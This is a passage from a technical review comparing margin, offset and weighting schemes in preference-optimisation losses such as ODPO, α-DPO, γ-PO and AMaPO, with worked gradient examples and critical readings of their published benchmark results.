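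| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 | 0.024 |
| 1 (same as DPO) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.230 |

When the score gap d is below 1, the offset is negative and the pair gets less gradient than under DPO. As z grows, the gradient approaches d times DPO's, so the offset effectively weights the pair by its score gap. A pair whose two scores are almost equal contributes almost nothing at any stage.

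In the sentiment task, most of the offset's effect comes from reducing the initial gradient for pairs with similar rewards. The reward is 1 minus the classifier's confidence for a negative review and 1 plus its confidence for a positive one. A two-class classifier is always at least 50% confident in the class it picks, so negative reviews score between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment differ by at most 0.5, and two with opposite sentiments by 1 to 2. A pair's initial gradient is at most about a third larger than DPO's. For two positive reviews that the classifier rates with 97% and 99% confidence, it is about a twenty-fifth of DPO's.

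The logarithm also makes the unit of the score matter. Multiplying every score by ten adds log 10, or 2.3, to every offset, which is equivalent to adding a constant margin like SimPO's. Changing α cannot undo this, because α also scales the differences between pairs' offsets. If f is the identity, changing the unit has the same effect as changing α. A developer who uses the logarithmic offset has to decide which score gap should count as 1, because the loss is the same as DPO's at that gap.

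### Sentiment and toxicity experiments

For the sentiment task, Amini and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT2-Large on movie reviews. They then sampled two continuations of each review prompt and used the classifier for both the label and the score gap. They trained with 14 values of β between 0.1 and 5 and sampled from each trained model with two random seeds, which gave 28 results per method. Each result consists of the average probability of positive sentiment and the KL divergence from the starting model. They compared the methods using the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on both measures.

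The toxicity task used GPT-Neo-2.7B, 10,000 prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, a toxicity classifier, and six values of β from 0.05 to 0.5.

| Task | Preference pairs | Share of the Pareto front from ODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5,000 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 7,500 | 66% |
| Sentiment | 10,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 8,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 9,000 | 100% |
| Toxicity | 10,000 | 57% |

These shares don't show how many results are on each front or how far apart the methods are. A share of 66% could be two results out of three, and 57% could be four out of seven. For the sentiment task, Amini and colleagues also report averages with β fixed at 0.5, which show the size of the effect.

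| Preference pairs | Positive sentiment, DPO | Positive sentiment, ODPO | KL, DPO | KL, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4.13 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 32.3 | 18.7 |

The 90% confidence intervals for ODPO and DPO do not overlap for sentiment at any of the three dataset sizes, but they overlap for KL at all three. SLiC-HF, which uses a constant margin of 1, had lower sentiment scores than both methods and no results on the Pareto front. This is good evidence that ODPO achieves more positive sentiment, at least when the same scores set the offsets and define success. The setup does not include the errors found in human ratings.

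The loss formula suggests why ODPO did better. DPO trains at full strength on pairs of reviews that the classifier scores almost equally, which changes the model's probabilities for little gain in sentiment, while ODPO gives those pairs little weight. If so, plain DPO might do as well after dropping every pair with a gap below 0.5. Amini and colleagues dropped only exact ties, so their comparison cannot show whether an offset works better than such a filter.

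The toxicity results depend heavily on dataset size. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came close to ODPO. Such a large change from 11% more data suggests that DPO was near a threshold that a slightly longer run might also have crossed.

If the toxicity reward is a plain probability, no gap can exceed 1, and ODPO gives every pair less gradient than DPO does at the same separation. Yet ODPO moved the model further. An optimiser such as Adam could explain this, because the relative weights of the pairs would then matter most, and ODPO gives relatively more weight to pairs with larger gaps.

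### Choosing the function and its strength

Amini and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with two alternatives to the logarithm of the gap: the gap itself and the difference between the logarithms of the two rewards. The three functions give very different offsets for the same pairs.

| Pair (rewards of preferred and rejected review) | Log of the gap | Gap itself | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
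| Both positive (1.9 and 1.6) | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Both negative (0.4 and 0.02) | −0.97 | 0.38 | 3.00 |
| Positive and negative (1.9 and 0.1) | 0.59 | 1.80 | 2.94 |

An offset equal to the reward gap never makes the loss less strict than DPO. It requires a larger margin for clear preferences and leaves weak ones close to DPO. An offset equal to the difference of the log rewards can be larger for two negative reviews than for a positive and a negative review, because the ratio of the rewards becomes very large when the lower reward is near zero.

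All three versions outperformed DPO with 5,000 pairs. The logarithm of the gap reached a positive-sentiment score of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4, while the gap reached the same score at a KL of about 1. The difference of logs fell in between. In this one task, the logarithm, which mainly relaxes weak pairs, was more efficient than the gap, which only adds to the push. ODPO's gains therefore don't show that strong preferences need a harder push.

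With 7,500 pairs and β at 0.5, Amini and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 and found a trade-off between reward and KL. The highest rewards came from α = 1 and the lowest KL from smaller values. The KL result fits poorly with the averages above for the same β and dataset size, where ODPO with α = 1 had a lower average KL than DPO (α = 0). The KL intervals overlap, so both patterns could be noise. They did not try values above 1, so the best reward lies at the edge of the range they searched.

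### Summarisation with human scores

For the third task, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J-6B on summaries of Reddit posts about relationships. Human raters had scored the summaries' overall quality on a seven-point scale. Amini and colleagues left out pairs with equal scores and again set the offset to the logarithm of the score difference.

On this scale the same formula has the opposite effect. The smallest possible gap, one point, gives an offset of zero, and the largest, six points, gives 1.79. No pair gets less gradient than under DPO, and pairs with a strongly preferred summary get more. The sentiment results are therefore weak evidence about this use of ODPO, even though the name and formula are the same.

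GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 100 test posts at five sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make the output more random). ODPO had the higher average win rate at every temperature, and Amini and colleagues report a significant difference at 0 and 0.5. They also compared the two models' summaries directly with each other.

| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
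|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO's win rate over DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

With 100 comparisons and no true difference, a win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. About 95% of results would fall between 40% and 60%, and only the 62% is outside that range. A single test has about a 2% chance of producing a result at least that far from 50%, and five independent tests have about a 10% chance of producing at least one.

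The average across temperatures is 53.6%. If all 500 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the 95% interval would run from about 49% to 58%. Because the comparisons reuse the same 100 posts, the uncertainty is probably larger. Detecting an advantage of this size with 80% power would take about 1,500 independent comparisons.

The direct comparison was almost even at temperature 0, where ODPO's lead against the human-written summaries was significant. The summarisation results are consistent with either a modest benefit from ODPO or none.

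### Adding a margin or multiplying the loss

A developer with graded preferences can also use the grade as a weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this with the Llama 2 margin on identical data. Their graded dataset codes a slightly better response as 1, a better one as 2 and a much better one as 3. Writing m for this number and g for the reward difference, the three losses are

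plain: −log σ(g)

margin: −log σ(g − m)

scaled: −m log σ(g)

Scaling a pair's loss by 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. If a pair has labels in both directions, giving them all the same weight doesn't change the optimal reward difference, but adding a margin on the labelled winner does.

The losses also differ in when they emphasise strong preferences. The next table shows the gradient for a much better response divided by the gradient for a slightly better one at the same reward difference. It includes ODPO's logarithmic offset, with score gaps of 3 and 1, for comparison.

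| Loss | Both pairs misranked (g = −3) | Equal rewards (g = 0) | Both ranked correctly (g = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin | 1.02 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Logarithmic offset | 1.03 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Scaled | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A margin gives the pairs nearly equal weight while the model ranks them wrongly, because the logistic gradient is already near its maximum. It emphasizes strong preferences mostly after the model ranks the pairs correctly. Scaling instead gives the strong preference three times the weight throughout.

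Wang and colleagues collected ratings from three to five annotators for most pairs, took the three most similar ratings and averaged them. They removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed by more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 training pairs. This filtering removed many of the near-ties for which a method like ODPO would relax the required margin, so the comparison is mostly about how to treat clear preferences of varying strength.

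They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. In a second set of runs, they started from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. They also trained chat models with DPO versions of the three losses and evaluated them.

| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, after learning ratings | DPO: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | DPO: Arena-Hard |
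|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

For reward models, scaling scored highest in both sets of runs. It was the only one of the three losses to improve on the 93.0 scored by the model trained only to predict ratings. The margin loss matched the plain loss when training from scratch and beat it by 0.3 points in the second set.

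The size of scaling's lead is less certain than its direction. A score near 92% on 2,985 equally weighted comparisons has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates and selected among four checkpoints by their scores on RewardBench, the same benchmark used for the test. All three losses had this advantage, but a lead of about one point could still come partly from a lucky checkpoint.

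Wang and colleagues explain the margin's weaker results with an example. When annotators rate a response as much better and the model already puts it ahead by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They say this could lead the margin version to undo correct predictions. The gradients don't support this, since they are nearly equal at that point (0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss) and both widen the correct gap. When the model instead ranks the same pair the wrong way round by 3, the scaled gradient is 2.86 and the margin gradient is 1.00, so scaling does more to correct serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues also suggest that scaling makes training more robust to annotation errors, which are more common among slight preferences. This is consistent with the relative weights in the table.

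For DPO, the choice of loss made no measurable difference. The AlpacaEval 2 results span 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 on each, and the Arena-Hard results span 0.3 points, with intervals of nearly 3 points either way. Wang and colleagues call scaled DPO the best of the three and take this as evidence that modelling preference strength helps. Its clearest lead is on MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn conversations that they had also used to choose checkpoints. It scored 8.74 there, against 8.66 for plain DPO.

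The value of β partly explains why the margin had so little effect. A search over 0.01 and 0.001 selected 0.001 for both the margin and scaled versions. With β that small, h would have to reach 3,000 for βh to equal the largest margin, which is unlikely in a run of roughly 210 steps. The gradient factors for the three ratings therefore stay close to σ(1), σ(2) and σ(3), or 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The margin acts as a nearly constant weight that gives the strongest preferences only 1.3 times the influence of the weakest. Scaling gave the strongest preferences three times the influence and still had no visible effect on the chat models.

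Later reward models have also used weights, which are sometimes called margins. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" that in fact multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much the two responses differ in quality. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses a weight based on the square root of preference strength, which compresses the differences between grades.

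### Modelling the rating itself

The margins of 1, 2 and 3 come from the order of the ratings, but annotators may not see the steps between ratings as equal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that margins and weights both lack a model of how people assign graded ratings. It extends this criticism to a third approach, which turns each rating into a probability that the preferred response is better, such as 95% for the strongest grade and 65% for the weakest. This third approach treats the rating as a measure of agreement and gives each pair a finite optimal reward difference, which is 2.9 for 95% and 0.6 for 65%.

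Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It places thresholds along the scale of reward differences and learns their positions from the data together with the rewards. For a response rated k levels better, the likelihood is the probability that a noisy reward difference falls between two neighbouring thresholds:

P(rating k) = σ(ζₖ₊₁ − g) − σ(ζₖ − g)

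Here ζₖ is the lower threshold for that rating and ζₖ₊₁ is the upper one. The probability of a rating of k or higher is σ(g − ζₖ), which is the Llama 2 formula with ζₖ as the margin. The graded margin therefore has a corresponding statistical model, but in that model a rating of "slightly better" is treated as "at least slightly better".

The upper threshold changes how the loss treats weak preferences. If "slightly better" covers reward differences from 1 to 2, the ordinal loss is smallest at 1.5. Above 1.5, it pushes the two rewards closer together, while the Llama 2 loss continues to separate them. Only the highest rating has no upper threshold. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the ordinal loss matched or outperformed margins and weights in tests on reward models. Their models predicted held-out ratings to within one level about 85% of the time.

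## Margins computed from the model's own probabilities

External scores cost money to collect, and most preference datasets lack them. Several methods therefore set each pair's margin from the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the two responses. Training computes these probabilities anyway, and DPO already contains a margin of this kind.

### The reference model as a margin

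Let g be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the trained model, and let g_ref be the same gap under the reference model. The log-ratio difference h equals g − g_ref, so the DPO loss becomes

loss = −log σ(βg − βg_ref)

Written this way, DPO is a loss on the trained model's log-probabilities with a margin of βg_ref. The margin differs from pair to pair but stays fixed during training, and it is negative whenever the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

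The margin is therefore strict where the reference model was right and lenient where it was wrong. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model favours the preferred response by 20 units in one pair and the rejected response by 20 units in another. The margins are 2 and −2. If training has shifted the model towards the preferred response by 5 units in the first pair and 15 in the second, the gradients are 0.038 and 0.018. The first pair's gradient is about twice as large, although the model still favours the rejected response by 5 units in the second pair.

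Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, plotted the reference gap during training and found that it fluctuated without a clear pattern. They concluded that the reference model does poorly at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones. This is unsurprising when the model generated both responses, since neither is then likely to be consistently more probable. If they are right, DPO's built-in margin is only weakly related to preference strength.

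### α-DPO

Wu and colleagues' own method, which they first released as α-DPO, starts from SimPO and adds a term for each pair to the constant margin:

loss = −log σ(βa − [γ + αM*])

Here βa is SimPO's per-token reward difference, M is βh, DPO's implicit reward difference, and M* is M standardized to zero mean and unit variance over the training data. Setting α to zero gives SimPO. With a positive α, the pairs that training has separated most get the largest margins.

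The margin depends on the model being trained, so training could lower the loss by shrinking the margin instead of improving the ranking. Wu and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which makes the optimiser treat the margin as a constant at each step. When they removed it, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 58.7% to 2.7% for a Llama 3 model and from 32.3% to 27.2% for a Mistral model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) confirms that the gradient with the stop-gradient has the usual form, βσ(γ + αM* − βa).

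The margins vary only modestly between pairs. Other developers who later tuned α-DPO as a baseline tried α from 0.01 to 0.2. Even at α = 0.2, a pair two standard deviations above the mean and a pair two below it have margins only 0.8 apart, so the adjustment changes their relative gradients by at most a factor of 2.2. At α = 0.05, the factor is at most 1.2.

Wu and colleagues' theoretical justification for the formula is loose in two places. They derive SimPO's constant margin by replacing DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution over tokens. But a uniform distribution gives any two responses the same average log-probability per token, so under SimPO's length normalisation the implied margin is zero. They also describe α = 1 as matching DPO. But at α = 1, in their formula without normalisation, the trained model's probabilities cancel from the value inside σ, leaving βg_ref − γ.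 Each pair's gradient would therefore stay the same size throughout training, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks.

They also relate M to a term in Token-level DPO, a method that controls the KL divergence at each token. They replace an average over possible next tokens with the log-ratio for the response. This approximation can be poor because a KL divergence cannot be negative, while that log-ratio is negative for every response that training has made more likely. Their measurements are more useful here than the approximation. As α rose, the KL divergence from the reference model stayed level or fell slightly compared with SimPO.

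| Training setup | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), SimPO | α-DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | α-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 43.8% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs ranked by a stronger reward model | 55.6% | 58.7% | 33.6% | 35.7% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 30.2% | 32.3% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct (9B) | 72.4% | 73.4% | 57.8% | 60.8% |

All eight differences favour α-DPO. The average gain on AlpacaEval 2 is 2.3 points, below the 3 points Wu and colleagues state in their text. They tuned every method, but α-DPO has one more setting to tune than SimPO. They note that the best value of this extra setting differs between the two benchmarks.

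Their ablations cast doubt on whether the gains come from a better measure of preference strength. In the second Llama 3 setup, they replaced M with a term based only on the reference model's probabilities. One version gave larger margins to pairs that the reference model ranked correctly, and the other gave those pairs smaller margins. Both versions scored 56.3%, compared with 55.6% for a constant margin. If the reference gap contained useful information about preference strength, reversing its sign should have lowered the score. A margin based only on the trained model's probabilities scored 57.2%, closer to the full method's 58.7%.

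### How γ-PO shares out the margin

Sun, Wu and colleagues proposed γ-PO in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. The method lowers the margin for pairs with a small reward gap and raises it for pairs with a large one, measuring the gap with the current model's implicit rewards. The researchers argue that a small gap signals an ambiguous preference, whose label may be noise. In their example, a user asks how to relieve work stress. Advice to go hiking is only slightly better than advice to stretch during breaks, while advice to share worries with friends or family is clearly better than advice to drink more alcohol. γ-PO can be added to either DPO or SimPO.

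Let z be a pair's current reward difference, which is βh for DPO and βa for SimPO. At each training step, γ-PO collects the values of z for 256 pairs, using a queue of recent pairs to supplement the current batch. It then finds the margins γᵢ that minimise

average of −log σ(zᵢ − γᵢ) + τ · KL(p ‖ uniform)

where pᵢ is pair i's share of the total margin and τ sets the strength of the penalty. (This τ is unrelated to the scaling factor in adaptive preference scaling.) The margins must average γ₀, the constant that SimPO would use. Finally, the model takes an ordinary training step with the new margins in the loss.

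Fixing the total stops the first term from pushing every margin towards minus infinity, which it would otherwise do because a lower margin always lowers the loss. Lowering one margin then means raising another. Raising a margin increases the loss least for pairs with a large z, where the loss is nearly flat. The KL term penalises any departure from equal shares.

At the optimum, the following quantity is the same for every pair:

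γ₀ σ(γᵢ − zᵢ) + τ log(γᵢ / γ₀)

The factor σ(γᵢ − zᵢ) also determines the pair's gradient, so pairs with larger gradients have smaller margins. When τ is very large, all margins equal γ₀ and the method becomes SimPO. As τ approaches zero, γᵢ − zᵢ becomes the same for every pair with a positive margin, so those pairs get equal gradients. γ-PO therefore weakens the logistic loss's usual emphasis on pairs that the model ranks badly.

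In this batch of three, the model ranks pair A wrongly, pair B correctly by a little and pair C correctly by a lot. Both γ₀ and τ are 1.

| Pair | Reward difference z | Gradient factor, constant margin of 1 | γ-PO margin | Gradient factor, γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 3 | 0.12 | 1.39 | 0.17 |

The margins for A and B fall and the margin for C rises. C's gradient grows by 40%, while those of A and B shrink by about 4%. The method still prioritizes misranked pairs, but less strongly. Pair A's gradient is about five times pair C's, down from seven times with a constant margin.

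### The link to label smoothing

Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε. It usually applies one value of ε to the whole dataset, giving the loss for the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the loss for the reversed label a weight of ε. Sun and colleagues argue that γ-PO does something similar with a different ε for each pair, smoothing ambiguous pairs more. They set the smoothed loss equal to γ-PO's loss and solve for ε:

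ε ≈ (γᵢ − γ₀) σ(γ₀ − z) / [log(1 + e^(z+γ₀)) − log(1 + e^(γ₀−z))]

The denominator is positive whenever z is positive, so a correctly ranked pair whose margin is below γ₀ gets a negative ε, which cannot be a probability. For the batch above, the formula gives an ε of about −8% for pair B and +1% for pair C, the opposite of the paper's claim.

The problem is that they match the values of the losses. Lowering a margin lowers the loss, whereas smoothing usually raises it. But both reduce the gradient, and training depends on the gradient. Matching gradients gives

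ε = [σ(γ₀ − z) − σ(γᵢ − z)] / [σ(γ₀ − z) + σ(γ₀ + z)]

which is 2.5% for pair A, 1.6% for pair B and −4.3% for pair C. The two pairs with reduced margins now have a small positive ε, as Sun and colleagues intended. Pair C's negative value means that γ-PO pushes it harder than an unsmoothed label would.

### γ-PO's gains over SimPO

Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO with SimPO on four chat models. For each prompt, they sampled five responses and kept the best and worst according to a strong reward model.

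| Base model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), SimPO | With γ-PO | AlpacaEval 2 (raw), SimPO | With γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | With γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 54.3% | 55.4% | 46.6% | 48.7% | 31.5% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 29.3% | 31.2% | 30.8% | 33.0% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct (9B) | 70.9% | 72.0% | 64.5% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (7B) | 33.3% | 39.0% | 28.2% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

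(The starting point of 34.1% given earlier for Qwen2.5 was the score of Robust DPO (rDPO), a method for noisy labels and the best of the competing methods on this measure. SimPO itself scored 33.3%, so the gain over SimPO is larger than stated there.)

Every score rises, and training takes less than 1% longer. The average improvement of 4.4% that Sun and colleagues report is relative, not in percentage points. On three of the models, the length-controlled gain is between 1.1 and 1.9 points, while the standard error of each raw win rate is about 1.4 or 1.5. The Arena-Hard gains of about six points on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 are less likely to be due to chance, though SimPO's original scores on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 were low, below those of DPO.

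It is less clear that varying the margins produced these gains. The optimality condition implies that no margin can be more than e^(γ₀/τ) times another. Sun and colleagues list γ from 0.15 to 0.5 and τ from 3 to 20. If the listed γ is γ₀, the largest margin for any model exceeds the smallest by at most 11%. The listed γ values may instead be the ratio γ/β, since they are similar to the 0.3 that Meng and colleagues used for this ratio on similar data. In that case, the largest margin can be at most 2.7 times the smallest for Qwen2.5, 1.5 times for Llama 3, 1.3 times for Gemma 2 and 1.04 times for Mistral.

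On Mistral, the margins are almost equal under either reading, and the adjustment changes the relative gradients of two pairs by less than 2%. That can hardly explain gains of about two points on all three measures, but a better constant might. γ-PO used 0.15 on Mistral, which is below the range of 0.3 to 1.0 searched for SimPO's γ. Running SimPO with γ = 0.15 would have separated the effect of the constant from that of the adjustment.

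### AMaPO's diagnosis and margin rule

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, take nearly the opposite view of which pairs should get a larger margin. They argue that preference losses give too much gradient to pairs the model already ranks correctly and too little to pairs it ranks wrongly. They call the first problem overfitting and the second underfitting, though neither term refers here to the usual gap between training and test performance.

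By this standard, DPO has both problems. Its margin depends on the reference model, so it can be high for a correctly ranked pair and low for a misranked one, as in the example with gaps of 20 and −20. SimPO's constant positive margin avoids underfitting but keeps widening the gap between responses even when it is already large enough.

Their remedy is a margin that depends on the pair's current reward difference. AMaPO uses SimPO's reward difference, βa, again written z here. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of z over the batch, and then

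d = max(0, μ(μ − z)/s)

The margin is zero if d is zero and βe^d otherwise. It is treated as a constant during optimisation, as in α-DPO. The mean is a proxy for an ideal threshold that would identify which pairs still need training. Deng and colleagues use the exponential to speed up learning on the hardest pairs and justify it by a link to perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model.

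The cut-off in this rule is the batch mean rather than zero, so once the mean is positive, a pair the model ranks correctly but less decisively than average still gets a margin. The margin jumps at the cut-off from zero to β, which Deng and colleagues set to 2 or 3. If β is 2 and the mean is 0.83, a pair just below the mean gets 2.5 times the gradient of a pair just above it. If the mean is negative, which is possible early in training, the formula reverses and gives margins to pairs above the mean.

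### The two rules on the same batch

The table shows the results of AMaPO with β = 2 on the three pairs used for γ-PO. It also shows each pair's share of the batch's total gradient, because Adam removes much of the effect of the gradient's overall size.

| Pair | z | AMaPO margin | AMaPO gradient factor | Share, constant margin of 1 | Share, γ-PO | Share, AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 5.05 | 1.00 | 54% | 52% | 52% |
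| B | 0.5 | 2.37 | 0.87 | 38% | 37% | 45% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 7% | 10% | 2% |

The misranked pair gets about half the gradient under all three rules. Its gradient factor is already 0.88 with a constant margin and cannot exceed 1, so even a margin of 5 adds little. AMaPO mainly shifts gradient from pair C to pair B, both of which the model already ranks correctly, while γ-PO shifts a little towards pair C. The numbers would differ in another batch, but the gradient factor of a misranked pair would still be capped at 1. In practice, the two methods therefore differ mostly in how far they separate pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

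### AMaPO's results

Deng and colleagues first measured ranking accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which the better and worse responses differ subtly. In its hard cases, the better response has the worse style.

| Training setup | RM-Bench average: DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | AMaPO | Hard cases: SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 55.8% | 56.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
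| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.2% | 58.6% | 23.3% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 53.2% | 54.9% | 55.2% | 55.5% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 53.4% | 55.7% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 22.4% | 24.0% |

AMaPO averages 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than SimPO. On hard cases, every model scores below the 50% expected from guessing, so they all still prefer the better-styled response most of the time. α-DPO's average comes within 0.4 points of AMaPO's in three of the four setups, even though α-DPO gives larger margins to the pairs that training has separated most.

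Deng and colleagues also measured ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset. When the test responses came from models absent from the training data, AMaPO beat SimPO by 5 to 8 points in the Mistral setups but stayed within about a point of it in the Llama 3 setups. On the same kinds of prompts and responses as in training, which they use as their test of underfitting, AMaPO scored 1.2 and 1.5 points higher than SimPO with Mistral and 0.8 and 0.4 points lower with Llama 3.

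Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the total probability of each response, but AMaPO trains on the average log-probability per token. The two measures can rank responses differently. For example, a 100-token response with a log-probability of −50 is more probable than a 200-token response with −80, but its average per token is lower (−0.5 versus −0.4). They treat the two rankings as equivalent, which holds only when the responses are equally long.

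AlpacaEval 2 shows a similar mix:

| Training setup | Length-controlled, SimPO | AMaPO | Raw, SimPO | AMaPO | Average length, SimPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 22.0% | 26.4% | 20.3% | 21.4% | 1,795 | 1,592 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 1,825 | 1,776 |
| Mistral-Base | 21.5% | 24.3% | 20.8% | 20.6% | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1% | 34.5% | 34.8% | 35.1% | 2,193 | 2,121 |

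The length-controlled win rate rises by 1.4 to 4.4 points, while the raw win rate changes by about one point or less. AMaPO's models give shorter answers than SimPO's and win about as often, so the length correction raises their score. Shorter answers benefit users who dislike padding, but the higher score is weaker evidence that the answers are better. The SimPO and DPO win rates match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests that Deng and colleagues copied them instead of retraining the models.

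The ablations conflict with the overfitting argument on one of the two models tested. On Llama-3-Base, also giving a margin to pairs above the batch mean lowered the length-controlled win rate from 26.4% to 22.3%, as the argument predicts. On Llama-3-Instruct, the same change raised it from 46.1% to 48.6% and the raw win rate from 41.3% to 45.0%, although the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Removing both the normalisation and the exponential also raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-Instruct, to 47.2%.

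The size of the batch used to estimate the mean also affects the results. In Llama-3-Base, the length-controlled win rate was 27.9% with 16 pairs, 26.4% with the default of 32 and 22.1% with 64, level with SimPO. A larger batch estimates the mean more accurately, and accuracy on RM-Bench's hard cases rose slightly. Deng and colleagues suggest that pushing too much on hard pairs makes the model's probabilities too concentrated and its answers worse.

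On MATH, a set of competition problems, AMaPO scored below SimPO in all four setups, though by less than half a point in three of them. Deng and colleagues suspect that a positive margin on correctly ranked pairs may help with mathematics, and their rule removes that margin.

### When the model is confidently wrong

A negative reward difference can mean that the label is wrong or that the model is. γ-PO reduces the pair's margin, which is appropriate if the label is wrong, while AMaPO raises it, which is appropriate if the model is wrong. Both methods have only the model's own probabilities for distinguishing the two cases.

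Work on noisy labels treats strong disagreement between model and annotator as a sign that the label may be wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) scores their agreement as tanh(z/2), where z is DPO's implicit reward difference. The score is −0.46 when z is −1 and −0.96 when z is −4. A score near −1 means that the model's implicit rewards strongly favor the rejected response, and AMaPO would normally assign its largest margins to such pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) instead estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, because flipped labels otherwise feed directly into DPO's gradient.

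A small positive difference is just as ambiguous, since it can come from a weak preference or from noisy labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives how label noise shifts DPO's optimal reward difference. If 90% of careful annotators would prefer a response but 20% of the recorded labels are flipped at random, the recorded share falls to 74% and the optimal difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05. γ-PO would treat the smaller difference as a weaker preference and lower the margin, although the noise has already reduced the separation that the model learns.

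Such errors can also reinforce themselves. If the starting model favours flattering answers, it will misrank many pairs in which annotators chose a blunt but correct one. γ-PO then pushes those pairs slightly less, so the bias lasts longer. The effect was only about 4% for pair A, and smaller at the published Mistral settings. AMaPO is instead vulnerable to flipped labels, but the extra harm is limited because the gradient has a ceiling and an ordinary logistic loss already pushes misranked pairs almost that hard.

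To address the noise problem, Sun and colleagues randomly flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels and retrained Mistral with each method. The scores below are averages of the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the Arena-Hard score.

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 29.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 24.9 | 26.3 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1 | 24.7 | 1.6 |

γ-PO stays ahead, but its lead doesn't grow with the noise. From clean labels to 20% flips, it loses 4.3 points and SimPO loses 3.8. A method that suppressed bad labels should lose less. Since the margins on Mistral were probably almost equal, the experiment may not have tested the mechanism at all. Random flips are also an easy kind of error, because they don't coincide with the model's own biases.

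Deng and colleagues report no comparable experiment. They argue that a model already tuned on preferences gives a more reliable estimate of the threshold because its reward differences are more often positive. They acknowledge that the batch mean may work less well with a poor starting model or noisy data, and leave better estimators to future work.

Computing the margin from the frozen reference model would break the feedback loop, because the trained model's mistakes could no longer affect the margin. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses the reference model because a margin that depends on the model being trained changes the objective at every step. Its margin is larger when both responses are improbable under the reference model. Any errors in the reference model's probabilities therefore stay in the margin for the whole run. The margin also measures how unfamiliar the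 two responses are, not how much better one is than the other.

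## Adjusting beta for each batch: beta-DPO

The methods covered so far change a pair's margin and leave beta fixed. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO's loss without adding a margin and varies beta during training. Beta rises for a batch in which the model separates the chosen and rejected responses more widely than usual, and falls when it separates them less.

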